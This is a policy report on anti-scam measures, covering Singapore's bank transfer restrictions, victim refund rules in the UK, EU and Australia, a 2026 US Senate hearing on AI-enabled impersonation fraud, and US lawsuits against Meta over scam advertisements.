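Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to deal with illegal material that users post, including fraud. The largest services have separate duties for paid advertisements, but the regulator, Ofcom, left those for a later stage. The early rules therefore left out the paid advertisements that fraudsters use to reach strangers, whereas Singapore's first advertiser checks left out unpaid posts.

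### Stopping the payment

In 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, the victims made the transfer themselves. Passwords and fingerprint checks do not stop these transfers, because the real customer is making them. The bank has to delay the transfer, refuse it or warn the customer.

A law described in Millennium Post's *Singapore passes law protecting scam victims* lets Singapore's police order banks to restrict the transactions of someone the police believe is being scammed. When a member of parliament asked about extending the orders to cryptocurrency exchanges and electronic wallets, Sun (2025) accepted in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* that scammers might use these services but said the government would start with banks.

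The police estimate that they and their partners kept victims from sending at least S$127.1 million in the first half of 2026. They froze another S$97.7 million after it reached accounts controlled by scammers or their helpers. The police call this money "recovered", though they had not necessarily returned it to the victims. Victims reported losing S$410.6 million in the same period, so these interventions evidently matter, though nobody can be certain how much people would have paid without them.

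Singapore's large banks have also begun sending a notice through their apps whenever they phone a customer. A fraudster can't make the notice appear, so this check, like calling an executive back, works no matter how convincing the fake voice is.

Losses from business email compromise in Singapore almost tripled to S$57.3 million, and cases rose from 156 to 262. Most of the increase in losses may come from one theft in April, when the firm whose chief executive obeyed a fake chairman sent US$36.3 million (about S$47 million). If the police counted that theft as business email compromise, the other victims together lost about S$10 million, roughly half the total for the first half of 2025.

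#### Who repays the victim

Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most people who are tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable.

The EU's planned rule is narrower. According to PYMNTS, banks will have to fully refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank or payment company, if the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank. This rule would not cover someone who invests after watching a fake video of Elon Musk, but they might still recover the money, because banks will also be liable if they lack adequate safeguards. TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees* reported that these include checking the recipient's account details and freezing suspicious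 payments on arrival.

Australia's draft rules propose automatic repayment of verified losses below A$3,000 (about US$2,000), without a full investigation. Such a rule could help many people while covering little of the money. In Singapore, 56.9% of scam cases in the first half of 2026 involved less than S$2,000 (about US$1,550). Even if every one of those roughly 9,570 victims had lost the full S$2,000, their losses would come to

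9,570 × S$2,000 ≈ S$19 million,

or less than 5% of the total. Australian losses may follow a different pattern, but a similar rule would refund the A$400 that the fake Roger Cook asked for and not the far larger sums that victims of such schemes often send later.

From 31 March 2027, Australians with larger losses will be able to take a bank, telecoms company or platform to the country's financial complaints authority. The authority received 6,706 scam complaints in 2025–26, up 12%, according to Martin (2026) in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*.

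The main argument for making companies pay is that they can do more about fraud than their customers. A bank sees thousands of transfers and can notice when several customers suddenly pay the same new account. A platform can reject an advertiser. Neither has much financial reason to act if the customer bears the loss, and the platform earns money from the advertisement. René Repasi, who negotiated the EU regulation for the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's *Payment services deal* that banks must share more of the burden "if they fail to do their part".

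Critics reply that people who expect a refund take less care. This is more plausible for a cheap purchase from an unknown shop than for a long investment fraud. Denise, the Ontario victim of a scam that impersonated Elon Musk, borrowed to invest more because she believed her money was growing, so a possible refund would hardly have influenced her. Britain's £100 deduction and its exception for gross negligence also give customers some reason to be careful.

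A better objection is that the wrong company may have to pay. The lawyers Galvin and Kiley (2026), in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules*, expect Australian victims to ask their bank for the money without helping it find out which platform or telecoms company the scammer used. The bank would then cover a loss that began with an advertisement it never saw, and in a share-tip scam like the Swedish one, it may not see an unusual payment either.

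Britain offers the closest thing to a test of whether making banks liable reduces fraud, but the result is unclear. Losses from fraudulent transfers rose by about £55 million in 2025, the first full year of compulsory repayment. Liability evidently did not make banks stop enough fraud to reduce the total, but losses might have risen further without it. The rise doesn't show that customers became careless, because investment scams grew most and fraudsters had more convincing advertisements to use. Losses to fake executives fell to a record low, but the repayment rule can explain little of that because it protects consumers, charities and very small businesses, not the larger companies these fraudsters usually target.

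### The Senate hearing and American lawsuits

On 29 July 2026 the US Senate Special Committee on Aging held a hearing on AI and fraud against older people. The witnesses listed in the committee's *The AI Deception Machine* included Amron and Deborah Del Mastro, who had lost money to one of the fake kidnapping calls. Amron asked Congress to strengthen protection against AI impersonation and hold accountable the people who create and distribute the fakes. Benda (2026) argued on behalf of the banks that seeing or hearing someone "can no longer be treated as proof of identity".

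Some of the figures before the senators were less reliable than they appeared. A report by the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) described the FBI's $893 million as losses "tied to AI-enabled scams", although the FBI's label requires only that a complaint mention AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) estimated that the true cost of online scams of all kinds was 7 to 25 times the reported $21 billion, or $147 billion to $525 billion.

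The leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging have backed bills that would mainly help after a fraud has begun. The GUARD Act, introduced in July 2025, would give state and local police specialised training in financial scams. The ReportScams.Gov Act of June 2026 would create a single website for reporting them, according to the committee's *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Unveil AI Report*. Neither description mentions a duty to verify advertisers, which Malaysia already imposes. Senator Mark Kelly introduced another bill on AI scams in June and wrote with Gillibrand to OpenAI, Meta and X to ask how they protect older users, according to his office's *At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

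A single reporting website could improve the evidence on deepfake fraud if it asked every victim whether they had seen or heard a familiar person, and kept a copy of the clip. Investigators would then no longer depend on victims happening to mention AI.

Victims can also sue the platforms, but in the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. In June 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in Calise v. Meta that Section 230 did not block a claim that Meta had broken its promises to users about fighting scam advertisements, though it did block claims that did not rest on a contract. The same month, a federal judge in California let the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest proceed with a lawsuit against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. Forrest argued that Meta was more than a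 host because its advertising software had helped create and target the advertisements. Neither ruling decided whether Meta was liable.
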